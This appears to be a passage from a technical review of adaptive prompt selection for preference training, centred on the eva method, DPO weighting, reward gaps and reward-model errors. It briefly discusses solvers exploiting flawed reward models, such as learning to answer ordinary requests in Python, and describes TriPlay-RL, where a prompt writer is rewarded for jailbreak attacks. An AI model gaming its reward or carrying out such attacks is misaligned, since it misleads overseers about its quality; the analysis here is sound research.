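$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$ sets the pair's weight. The solver normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every contrast $\Delta_\theta$ is zero at first and every pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(0)$, or one half, whether its reward gap is 0.6 or 0.02.

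The weights also change slowly. A contrast of 2 nats lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.475, and it takes about 22 nats to reach 0.25. If the gap is 0.1, the solver should stop at 2 nats, but DPO keeps pushing the responses apart almost as hard as before.

The way eva labels its pairs makes this worse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a reward 0.1 higher than the other's wins only 52.5% of comparisons. If the training labels followed those odds, the reversed labels would balance the others when the contrast reached 2 nats. But eva always labels the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the loss keeps falling however large the contrast gets. In practice, the contrast depends on when training stops as well as on the rewards.

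DPO initially gives every preference pair equal weight, regardless of the size of its reward gap. Selecting prompts by reward gap restores some of that information. If eva draws a prompt with a gap of 0.6 thirty times as often as one with a gap of 0.02, the first prompt has more influence on training. The correction is only partial because most of the training prompts are rewrites of the selected ones, and their gaps may differ.

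In RLOO, which eva uses in its main online runs, advantages grow in proportion to the spread of the rewards, so a prompt with twice the spread already has about twice the influence on each update. Sampling that prompt twice as often would give it roughly four times the influence overall. The same selection rule therefore emphasizes large reward gaps much more in RLOO than in DPO.

### The contrastive curriculum hypothesis

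Ye and colleagues use the identity to argue that eva's selection rule suits DPO. The best solver would have the largest contrast on the prompts with the largest reward gaps, and a larger contrast means a lower loss. They therefore propose the contrastive curriculum hypothesis, that favouring prompts with a high contrast makes preference training more efficient and helps it generalise.

The first step is correct. Every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. For the best solver under the KL penalty, the loss would be 0.437 on a pair with a gap of 0.6 and 0.683 on one with a gap of 0.02. The loss can therefore fall much further on the first pair.

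But the identity doesn't show that training on the first pair produces a better model. It describes the solver at the end of an ideal training process, whereas the choice of prompts matters because real training is limited. It also concerns one prompt at a time, so it doesn't capture how learning from that prompt affects others. And the solver may easily reach a low loss without learning much. If five responses are good and the sixth is gibberish, the reward gap is large, but the solver can lower the loss just by making the gibberish less likely.

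In one ablation, favouring small gaps removed nearly all of eva's gain. This fits the hypothesis, but noise in the small gaps would explain it equally well. A better test would compare medium gaps with very large ones, after removing the pairs that the reward model can't rank reliably.

### Stale responses and online DPO

Another problem with offline training is that the solver changes while its training data stays the same. With 10,000 prompts, batches of eight and two passes over the data, an offline DPO round in eva takes 2,500 updates. By the end, the solver is learning from responses it generated 2,500 updates earlier.

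DPO can still train on these responses because its loss doesn't require them to come from the current solver, but they may be the wrong ones to train on. Suppose the stored responses to a prompt score 0.8 and 0.3, and the solver now usually scores 0.85. DPO still trains the solver to prefer the 0.8 response to the 0.3 one, although the solver seldom produces anything as bad as either.

The reward gaps become outdated too, but each prompt's share of the training set is already fixed. DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the solver has learned to separate, but too slowly to have much effect. With $\beta = 0.05$, a pair with a contrast of 10 nats still has a weight of 0.38.

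Online DPO samples new responses from the current solver during training and forms the preference pairs from them. The same responses also provide an up-to-date estimate of regret. This makes the system more complicated, because it has to alternate between generating responses, scoring them and updating the solver.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much fresh responses matter when the pool of prompts is fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers and, in separate runs, on ordinary user requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the mathematics runs and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the user-request runs.

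| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generating model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO, refreshed at every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO was clearly worse than the other methods, but on mathematics, refreshing the model generating responses only once every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as refreshing it after every update. If this holds in other settings, a version of eva that updated its responses and reward gaps about every hundred steps might get most of the benefit of online training.

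When rewards only mark responses as right or wrong, online DPO can't form a preference pair from a prompt whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. GRPO can't learn from these prompts either. Lanchantin and colleagues skip such prompts, which made up roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

Ye and colleagues also combined eva with online DPO, starting from the original Gemma model:

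| Method | Training prompts | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 10,000 | 52.1 | 8.66 | 55.2 |
| Online DPO with eva | 10,000 | 55.0 | 8.85 | 55.4 |
| Online DPO with eva | 20,000 | 60.4 | 8.93 | 56.5 |
| Online DPO with eva | 30,000 | 61.7 | 9.01 | 59.1 |

With equal numbers of prompts, eva leads by 2.9 points on Arena-Hard under online DPO, compared with 4.7 points under RLOO. The 2.9-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors if the judge's verdicts differ on 100 of the 500 questions. As with RLOO, the last two rows have no ordinary runs of the same length for comparison. Two offline rounds of DPO on a total of 20,000 human prompts reached 59.8%, 0.6 points below online DPO with eva at 20,000.

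Switching from offline to online DPO made little difference by itself here. One round of offline DPO scored 51.6% on Arena-Hard, and online DPO with the same number of prompts scored 52.1%. Lanchantin and colleagues found a much bigger difference, which may depend on training length or settings.

### eva with SPPO, SimPO and ORPO

eva doesn't depend on one training method. Ye and colleagues also tested it offline with three others: self-play preference optimization (SPPO), simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). They place different demands on the rest of the system.

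| Method | Reference model | Type of reward model used with eva | Passes over the data per round | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Needed | Scores one response at a time | 2 | 8 |
| SPPO | Needed | Compares two responses | 6 | 8 |
| SimPO | Not needed | Scores one response at a time | 1 | 32 |
| ORPO | Not needed | Scores one response at a time | 1 | 8 |

SimPO and ORPO are simpler to run because they don't need the reference model's probabilities. SPPO is the most demanding because its six passes amount to 7,500 updates per round on stored responses, three times as many as DPO, and it needs a reward model that compares responses. To calculate a reward gap, eva must turn those comparisons into a score for each response, for example by averaging that response's chances of beating the others.

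Those averages can hide clear preferences. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Each response wins half of its comparisons on average, so all three have the same score and the reward gap is zero. The Bradley-Terry model rules out such cycles, but SPPO is designed for preferences that may not follow it.

For each method, Ye and colleagues compared a second round with eva to one on new human prompts, as they did for DPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard.

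| Method | After first round | Second round, eva | Second round, new human prompts | eva's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 1.2 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 6.1 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 3.1 |

On the same rough assumption about sampling error, eva's lead with SimPO is about three standard errors. Its lead with ORPO could be due to chance, and its lead with SPPO certainly could be. But eva leads with all four methods, including by 0.3 points with DPO, and its average lead is 2.7 points. It also beats new human prompts on MT-Bench with all three methods in the table, by 0.14 to 0.16.

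The size of the lead varies mostly because the human-prompt scores vary. After a second round with eva, the four methods score between 58.9% and 60.7%, while after a second round on human prompts they score between 54.6% and 59.8%. DPO gained 8.2 points from new human prompts, and the other methods gained only 2.0 to 2.4. Either DPO benefits unusually from new human prompts, or some of these single runs scored high or low by chance. I would therefore not conclude that eva works especially well with SimPO.

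These results also give the contrastive curriculum hypothesis little support. The identity compares the solver with a reference model. SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model, yet eva's lead was larger with both of them than with DPO or SPPO. Rewritten prompts may help for reasons unrelated to the DPO loss, though four runs are too few to be conclusive.

### Self-play between responses

SPPO and eva use different kinds of self-play. Ye and colleagues describe methods such as SPPO and Nash learning from human feedback as symmetric self-play, where both players write responses to the same prompt. Their own method, eva, is asymmetric because one player supplies the prompts.

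In a symmetric game, each player tries to write responses that a judge prefers to the other's:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

$P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ given the prompt $x$. The solution is a solver that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any opponent. In the cycle example, this solver would write A, B and C equally often, because some opponent could beat any other mixture more than half the time.

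The prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is fixed in this game. As in ordinary RLHF, prompt frequencies don't affect the solution if the solver can set its behaviour on each prompt separately. Symmetric self-play therefore changes how responses are judged but gives no way to choose training prompts. eva chooses prompts without changing how responses are judged, so the two can be combined. In eva's SPPO runs, eva changes the prompts between rounds, and SPPO trains the solver on competing responses to them.

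### Do difficult examples harm DPO?

Research on preference data offers another check on eva's selection of prompts with large gaps, but "difficult" can describe either a prompt that is hard to answer well or a pair of responses that is hard to rank, usually because they are of similar quality. A difficult prompt can produce an easy pair if one response solves it and the other fails badly. eva selects prompts with easy pairs and then makes those prompts harder to answer well.

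Curri-DPO (2024) orders preference pairs from easy to difficult. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The solver trains first on pairs of the best and worst responses, then on the best and third-best, and finally on the best two, with an updated reference model at each stage. This curriculum is not adaptive because its order is fixed in advance.

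Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that DPO should leave out the most difficult pairs. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other. A high loss means the model can't predict the pair's ranking. They did this three times, which took six extra models and about as much training as three full DPO runs.

On UltraFeedback, including the harder half of the pairs in training lowered the win rate of four models by 9.4% on average, as judged by ArmoRM. The paper's method, Selective DPO, uses only the easier half. The next table compares it with ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so the settings may not match exactly.

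| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Removing the difficult pairs mattered more than ordering the rest, since shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. This is a problem for Curri-DPO, which trains on easier pairs before harder ones, at least if its last stage contains many pairs that are too difficult.

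Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to the models' limited capacity. In a test with models of three sizes, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. They also doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. This is a weak test, since reversing them all would help only if more than half were wrong. In a better test, they used ArmoRM to correct individual labels, which raised Mistral's length-corrected score by only 0.3 points.

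Other results also favour easy pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels and found that DPO did worse as the pairs got harder. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports a similar experiment. Pairs with the smallest gaps between the two responses gave the worst results, but medium gaps did about as well as large ones on one of the two benchmarks.

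However, Pang and colleagues improved the solver by using the difficult pairs for ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred response without comparing it with the rejected one. The problem with DPO is that it controls only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. That difference can grow by 2 nats when the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 nat and the rejected one's falls by 3. When two good responses are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the probability of the other.

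Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They calculate $\beta\Delta$ for each pair with a model that has already had preference training, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. They report that this beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. This directly conflicts with Gao and colleagues, because under their loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, the pairs with the smallest $\beta\Delta$ have the highest loss.

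Qi and colleagues argue theoretically that pairs with a small contrast have larger gradients. But the gradient depends on the contrast in the model being trained, and they usually measure the contrast in a different model. The new model starts with a contrast of zero and a weight of one half on every pair, so the argument doesn't show that it learns more from the selected pairs. Their rule also ranks negative values first, so it favours pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label, although they call such pairs undesirable. They may still have found something useful in their experiments, but I find the evidence against very difficult pairs more convincing.

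Removing too many pairs can also hurt performance. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 20% or 40% of pairs with the smallest differences had little effect under either of two filtering rules, but discarding 90% sharply lowered performance. The drop may have occurred because some difficult pairs are useful or because too little data was left.

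The more direct challenge to eva, which concerns prompts, comes from *R.I.P.* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues assume that low-quality prompts lead to poor and highly varied responses, so they treat a large reward gap as a sign of a bad prompt. They report that filtering prompts by the gap and by the quality of the rejected response raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 8.7%. But the benefit doesn't seem to be general, because in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) a similar filter on another dataset, HelpSteer3, lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model.

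Both views of large reward gaps are plausible. A request for a week of dinners may produce varied responses because the solver only sometimes plans well, while a vague request may produce them because the solver has to guess what the user wants. We can't tell these cases apart from the reward gap alone. The rejected response's score might help, but it can also be low because the reward's baseline on each prompt is arbitrary.

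The findings on difficult pairs are less of a problem for eva, because the way it forms pairs already avoids many of them. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of six responses are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two responses chosen at random. These experiments don't show whether DPO works equally well with more difficult prompts. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer to an adaptive approach. It uses a grid based on two measures of difficulty, and one version chooses the next group of examples according to the model's progress. The paper reports the best results for that version, but the method reorders existing data and doesn't write new prompts.

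## What reward models measure when they set prompt difficulty

A large reward gap may come from uneven ability, a vague prompt, or bad scoring by the reward model. On open-ended prompts, adaptive systems have to infer difficulty from a reward model or an LLM judge, so scoring errors affect both which prompts the solver sees and what it learns from them.

### Four signals on the same rewards

Language Self-Play and J-Zero reward their prompt writers when the solver's mean reward is low. J-Zero then trains the solver on the prompts whose rewards have the largest standard deviation. eva uses the reward gap instead, and LLM-as-a-Tutor compares two responses directly.

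Suppose six responses to prompt A earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and six responses to prompt B earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Signal | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Best minus worst (the reward gap) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best minus average | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chance that two of the six differ | 60% | 60% |

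Every reward for A is 0.3 away from the mean, so its variance is 0.09. Only two of the rewards for B are that far away, so its variance is a third as large. A system that samples in proportion to variance would draw A three times as often as B, while eva would draw them equally often. The variant of eva that subtracts the second-best reward would never draw A, although that variant did as well as the default in the ablation by Ye and colleagues.

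The best measure depends on how the solver trains. In eva, the DPO pair would score 0.8 and 0.2 on both prompts, so the gap is enough. GRPO uses all six responses, so the two prompts produce different advantages, and the variance reflects this difference but the gap doesn't. On A, the advantages are +1 for three responses and −1 for the other three. On B, they are +1.73 and −1.73 for the two extreme responses and zero for the rest.

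A pairwise judge that detects every difference would treat the two prompts alike. But the differing pairs on A are all 0.6 apart, while on B one pair is 0.6 apart and eight are 0.3 apart. A judge that misses differences below 0.4 would detect a difference 60% of the time on A and 7% of the time on B, so a less sensitive judge behaves more like variance.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the mean determines all these signals:

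| Correct out of six | Variance | Reward gap | Best minus average | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.83 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The reward gap now only shows whether a prompt's results are mixed, which is the test DAPO uses to filter prompts. Variance is highest for prompts that the solver gets right half the time. The best reward minus the average equals the failure rate when at least one response is correct, so this measure favours harder prompts. With six rollouts, its expected value peaks at a success rate of about 30%. A rule that selects for low mean reward would pick the prompt in the first row.

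With a reward model, the mean is no longer linked to the other signals. The model's scores on each prompt have an arbitrary baseline, which cancels when a system subtracts one score from another, but J-Zero may reintroduce it. Before measuring the spread, Chu and colleagues map each score to a number between 0 and 1, apparently with the logistic function. Scores of 1 and −1 then become 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores were 10 higher, they would become 0.99998 and 0.99988, and the spread would almost disappear. J-Zero would therefore favour prompts whose scores happen to lie near zero.

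### Scoring error looks like regret

Suppose all six responses to a prompt are equally good, so that no real gap exists, but the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$ to each score. The expected gap is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i - \min_i r_i\big] \approx 2.5\,s.$$

If $s$ is 0.1, the prompt will appear to have a gap of about 0.25. More rollouts widen the apparent gap because a larger sample is more likely to include extreme errors. With 16 rollouts, the expected gap is about $3.5s$. Variance doesn't grow with the number of rollouts in this way, but it still includes error that can be mistaken for a difference in quality.

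The error distorts sampling most when it varies between prompts. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 prompts, each with equally good responses, of which the reward model scores 900 with an error of 0.05 and 100 with an error of 0.2. Sampling in proportion to the gap would give those 100 prompts about 31% of the draws. Sampling in proportion to variance would give them 64%, which may be one reason variance did so poorly in eva's ablation.

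DPO would then train the solver to prefer the response with the most positive scoring error to the one with the most negative. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, and its errors depend on features of the text, such as length or format. The solver can learn those features, whereas much of the effect of random errors would average out over many prompts. Kuba and colleagues, for example, found that the solver had learned to answer ordinary requests in Python.

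An advantage of pairwise judgement is that the judge can declare two responses equally good, whereas a reward model almost never gives two different responses the same score. Kim and colleagues also argue that language models judge more accurately when they compare two responses than when they score one at a time. If the tutor wrongly rates one of two equally good responses as better, it leaves the prompt unchanged. The same mistake makes eva more likely to select the prompt and generate four more from it.

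The tutor's judgements seem to follow the solver's ability. In its first pass, the tutor added constraints to 8.1% of prompts for a solver with 0.6 billion parameters and to 40.5% for one with 4 billion. But the tutor's comparisons don't measure the size of a difference, so it can decide whether to change a prompt but can't rank thousands of prompts by how much the solver would learn from them.

### Why training still needs reward variance

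It might seem safer to prefer prompts on which the scores barely differ, but the solver would then learn very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for the RLHF objective. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by an amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

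Here $\pi_0$ is the solver at the start of training, the average runs over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty and the network. If the average variance falls by a factor of eight, the minimum time doubles. Training on prompts like B instead of prompts like A would raise the minimum time by 44%. The minimum time rises because the gradient shrinks when the solver's likely responses all receive similar rewards. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient can't grow back quickly.

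The bound holds for any reward, including the true quality of the responses. Training can therefore take arbitrarily long even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly, if it gives them nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains the solver quickly, because it gives a high score to one good response that the solver already sometimes writes. This construction uses a simplified setting where the solver controls the probability of each response separately.

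The bound supports removing prompts whose scores are nearly tied, but it gives weaker support for choosing those with the largest spread. It shows that low variance guarantees slow progress, but it also allows slow progress when variance is high. The variance includes the reward model's errors, so a system can raise it by choosing prompts whose responses are scored inaccurately. The bound also assumes training on the plain objective with exact gradients, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in score.

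The experiments show why both variance and accuracy matter. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback prompts with seven reward functions. ArmoRM, eva's default reward model, stood in for the true reward. Initial reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy correlated negatively. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

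Five of the seven reward functions were reward models that differed only in their training data. Some of their preference pairs came from the solver's responses and the rest from the dataset. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of variance in a model's scores on the solver's responses that reflects real differences in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, this share is $\sin^2(\pi(a-\tfrac12))$ for a model with accuracy $a$.

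| Training prompts with pairs from the solver | Reward variance | Accuracy on the solver's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses | Estimated real share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 23% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 13% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 7% |

The model in the last row ranks 76% of dataset pairs correctly, but it does little better than chance on the solver's own responses, which are the ones an adaptive system has to score. More than 90% of the variance there is probably error. These reward models are small, and current ones should do better. But responses from one solver to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they are harder to rank than the varied responses in a benchmark.

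### Prompts the reward model cannot judge

Prompt selection can only favour badly scored prompts already in the pool. Most of eva's training prompts come from rewriting, which can create new badly scored prompts that are unlike the reward model's training data.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some practical evidence that this matters. It describes the full training of an open model with 106 billion parameters by a team at Amazon. Training against a learned reward model was the last of eight stages because the team considered this reward the easiest to exploit. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and considered prompts from three public datasets. The table shows the reward model's average scores for the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset.

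| Dataset | Preferred | Rejected | Difference | Average tokens, preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.1 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.2 | −8.4 | 4.2 | 79 |

A rule that selects prompts with low mean reward would treat the short conversations in HH-RLHF as by far the hardest. Chang and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores this way, because they do not share a zero point across datasets.

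HelpSteer3 worked badly in training, although a rule that favors large gaps would choose it. Its instructions were broader and more complex, and the reward model had trouble scoring the solver's responses to them consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues also ruled out instruction-following and agentic prompts for this stage, because the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. They chose HH-RLHF, after filtering out examples with empty or otherwise degenerate responses. Training on these prompts raised the win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% and on its creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%.

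This may be a problem for eva, since adding constraints is one of its main ways of making a prompt harder. The evidence is indirect, though, because the differences in the table come from stored responses rather than rollouts by the solver being trained. Large differences between datasets also don't show that large gaps are misleading within a dataset. Chang and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the runs they rejected.

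They object to the reward model, not to hard prompts as such. In earlier stages, where rewards were more reliable, they dropped prompts that the solver always got right and, in most of those stages, prompts it never got right. They trained instruction following separately, with an LLM judge that scored responses against a rubric. LLM-as-a-Tutor similarly writes a new criterion for every constraint it adds, to specify what the judge should check.

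### eva with stronger reward models

If scoring errors were limiting eva's performance, a better reward model should improve it. Ye and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork model more than three times its size when training with DPO, and PairRM-0.4B with a version 20 times larger when training with SPPO.

| Training | Reward model | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
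| DPO | ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |
| DPO | Skywork, 27 billion | 60.3 | 8.75 | 56.1 |
| SPPO | PairRM, 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 8.78 | 51.9 |
| SPPO | PairRM, 8 billion | 60.2 | 8.89 | 52.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that eva's gains grow with the quality of the reward model, but the evidence is weak. With DPO, the Arena-Hard score rose by 0.2 points, which is one prompt out of 500, and the MT-Bench score fell. The larger PairRM model improved all three scores, but its 1.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is only six or seven prompts. Both gains on AlpacaEval 2 are below one point. They note that the effect is clearer on AlpacaEval 2 and suggest that the reward models' training data may be the reason. If so, part of the gain would reflect a closer match to that benchmark.

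Even a large improvement wouldn't show that better scores had led to better prompts, because the same scores also determine the training pairs. Selecting prompts with one reward model and labeling the training pairs with another could separate the two effects. Training on randomly chosen prompts with the stronger reward model would also help.

The DPO difference may be small because ArmoRM is already accurate enough for these prompts, or because the two reward models make many of the same mistakes. The larger reward model may also not suit this solver. When Razin and colleagues trained several solvers with four public reward models, the reward model that produced the largest true gain varied by solver.

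### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Researchers usually use one to make exploitation harder, and Razin and colleagues say it may also lower the risk that all of a solver's likely responses get nearly the same score.

How much averaging reward models improves difficulty estimates depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the error, so the false gap for six equally good responses falls from $2.5s$ to about $1.3s$. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four reduces the gap only to about $2.0s$, and no number of models can reduce it below about $1.8s$. Reward models trained on similar preference data may well share a bias toward long or confidently worded responses, which averaging would not remove.

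Two reward models could be more useful if, instead of averaging their scores, one picked the best and worst responses and the other measured the gap between them. If the responses are equally good and the models' errors are independent, the expected gap is zero, because the errors that determine the first model's picks don't predict the second model's errors. This would require extra scoring but no extra rollouts.

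Estimating the error on each prompt would also help. With six rollouts, a gap of 0.5 is strong evidence of a real difference if $s$ is 0.05, but no evidence if $s$ is 0.2, because errors of that size produce such a gap by themselves. Disagreement within an ensemble could give a rough estimate of $s$, though it would miss mistakes that the models share. Neither eva nor J-Zero makes this kind of correction, so it is unknown whether it would improve their results.

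A prompt with unreliable scores is a bad choice for training the solver but a good one for human comparison. Das and colleagues use uncertainty to select prompts for human comparison in active preference learning.

### Fresh labels and co-trained evaluators

The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on different mixes of data suggest that labels would be most useful if most of them compared the solver's own responses. As the share of prompts with pairs from the solver rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy on the solver's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, and the real part of the variance grew about sixfold by the rough estimate above. But accuracy on dataset responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. A share of 75% kept nearly all of the improvement and lost only 3 points on dataset responses. ArmoRM supplied all the labels in this experiment, and human labels would be noisier. People would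 also have to label new responses as the solver and the prompts change, which would bring back some of the human work that eva and Language Self-Play are meant to save.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety game that gets its fresh labels from other models. The game trains a prompt writer, a solver and an evaluator in turn. The evaluator's label determines the solver's reward, which is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful response. The writer is rewarded for attacks that succeed against several models and penalized for repeating earlier ones.

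To train the evaluator, the system collects the writer's attacks and the responses to them. Several safety models vote on whether each response is safe, and other models then judge whether it is useful. If the writer finds prompts that the evaluator misjudges, those prompts enter the evaluator's next training set with labels that don't depend on its scores.

Tan and colleagues report that evaluators of three sizes became steadily more accurate. Over ten iterations, the attack success rate against their 14-billion-parameter solver on JailBreakBench also fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, while the solver's scores on four tests of reasoning and instruction following hardly changed. However, the accuracy test is probably too easy. Its examples come from a single model, and Tan and colleagues kept only those on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, which removes the ambiguous cases where an evaluator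 is most likely to fail. The voting models also stay the same throughout, so we can't expect the evaluator to correct mistakes that most of them share.

Chu and colleagues train J-Zero's judge without outside labels, using two kinds of response pairs. In the first, they assume that the solver's response is better than the prompt writer's. In the second, the writer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the writer combines the answers. The combined response should be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

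Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, compare the responses in each pair in both orders. Claude agreed that the solver's response was better in 87.9% of cases in the first round, but agreement later fell to about 66%. The combined response won only 21.1% of its comparisons in the first round and didn't pass 50% until the fourth, but it later reached 70% to 80%. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels were right.

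Training the judge still seems to have helped. The version with a frozen judge matched the version with a trained one for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Removing the combined responses from the judge's training lowered scores more than removing the comparisons between solver and writer, despite the bad early labels. An obvious improvement would be to leave the combined responses out until they start to win, but Chu and colleagues needed an outside model to find out when that happened. A system without one would have no direct way to determine when to add them.

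## Whether benchmark gains show scalable alignment

Papers on adaptive prompts often call their methods scalable, which can mean at least three things:

- Continued training: the model keeps improving after its developers run out of new human prompts.
- Lasting gains: adaptive prompts still beat ordinary training when both get more compute or a larger model.
- Reliable supervision: the reward still favours the better response on tasks where people can't judge the answers.

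Whether a model can keep training is largely independent of whether its supervision is reliable. A model could train indefinitely on prompts it wrote itself and only get better at scoring well on a flawed reward model. Many readers will take "scalable alignment" to mean reliable supervision, because that is the subject of research on "scalable oversight".

### What eva's developers claim

Ye and colleagues mainly claim that training can continue. They also claim, to a limited extent, that the gains last, reporting that eva keeps improving the solver over several rounds and benefits from better reward models. They don't claim that the supervision is reliable. In their theory, they assume that the reward model is an oracle that stays fixed throughout training, and they warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations. Kuba and colleagues likewise claim that Language Self-Play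 removes the need for training data, but accept that the reward model and human knowledge of the physical world limit the solver.

The best evidence for continued training comes from online eva. The solver started with a pool of 10,000 human prompts, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 55.0% after 10,000 training prompts to 61.0% after 30,000. An ordinary run would have used every human prompt once before that rise began, so the result is what we would expect if the claim is true. Longer responses are an unlikely explanation because the benchmark corrects for length. The main weakness is that there is no control run that trains for equally long on the original prompts.

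There is less evidence that the gains last. With 10,000 prompts per round, offline eva's gains had almost vanished by the third round, although the score was still rising with 20,000 prompts. Every eva experiment used the same 9-billion-parameter solver, so the results don't show whether a larger model would benefit as much. Kim and colleagues report benchmark gains from their tutor only at 1.7 billion parameters, where the instruction-tuned model gained 1.5 points and the base model gained 1.3.

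Ye and colleagues also note that their best solver beat Claude 3 Opus on Arena-Hard and matched Gemini 1.5 Pro, although both are far larger. The comparison uses models from early 2024 and only one solver size, so it doesn't show how eva's benefit changes with scale. The result also suggests that Arena-Hard measures something narrower than general ability, since few people would expect a 9-billion-parameter model to be the better assistant overall.

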